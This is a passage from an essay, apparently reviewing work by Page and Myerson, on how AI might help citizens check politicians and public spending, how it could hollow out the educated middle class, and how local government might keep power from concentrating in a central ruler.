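Page thinks AI could also help people control their governments. Checking a politician's claim against the evidence, or against what the politician said five years ago, takes time and skill that few voters have. An AI agent could do it in seconds, and politicians who expected to be caught might make fewer false claims. Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions got better at telling true statements from false ones. People who used an ordinary internet search improved about as much, so the experiment doesn't show that AI informs voters better than the tools they already have.

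Monitoring public spending may be a stronger example, because few people would do it by hand. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, searches the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones. This works in Brazil because the claims are public and journalists and voters can act on them. Page adds that AI would have to serve its user, and that competition and openness would have to stop AI companies from biasing its answers. A ruler who licensed every AI model could keep these conditions from being met.

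Myerson, who modelled the ruler and his captains, is also worried about the middle class. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Motors replaced muscle in the nineteenth century, while electricity carried information faster and so made human brains more useful. Large organizations then needed millions of educated people to process that information, and Myerson thinks this literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace the networkers, which would leave fewer people in control of larger organizations.

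He suggests taxing AI to subsidize human education, because people will invest less in skills if they expect a lower reward for them. He also wants countries to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions. His earlier paper *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) starts by observing that people everywhere depend on local groups, many with leaders who answer to their members, and that national states impose their authority on top of these groups. In work on federalism, he has argued that successful mayors and governors can build a reputation and then compete for national office, so local elections produce credible alternatives to the people in power.

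When private wealth and strikes no longer give citizens much leverage, local government could replace some of what they lost. A mayor with a budget and a police force can refuse an order from the capital more effectively than a dismissed clerk can. In China, the provinces' influence in the party helped Deng introduce market reform. But a mayor needs income that the central government can't cut off. If a few national AI companies did nearly all production and the ruler collected the tax, local governments would depend on grants from the capital, and mayors would have about as little independence as Soviet factory managers had.
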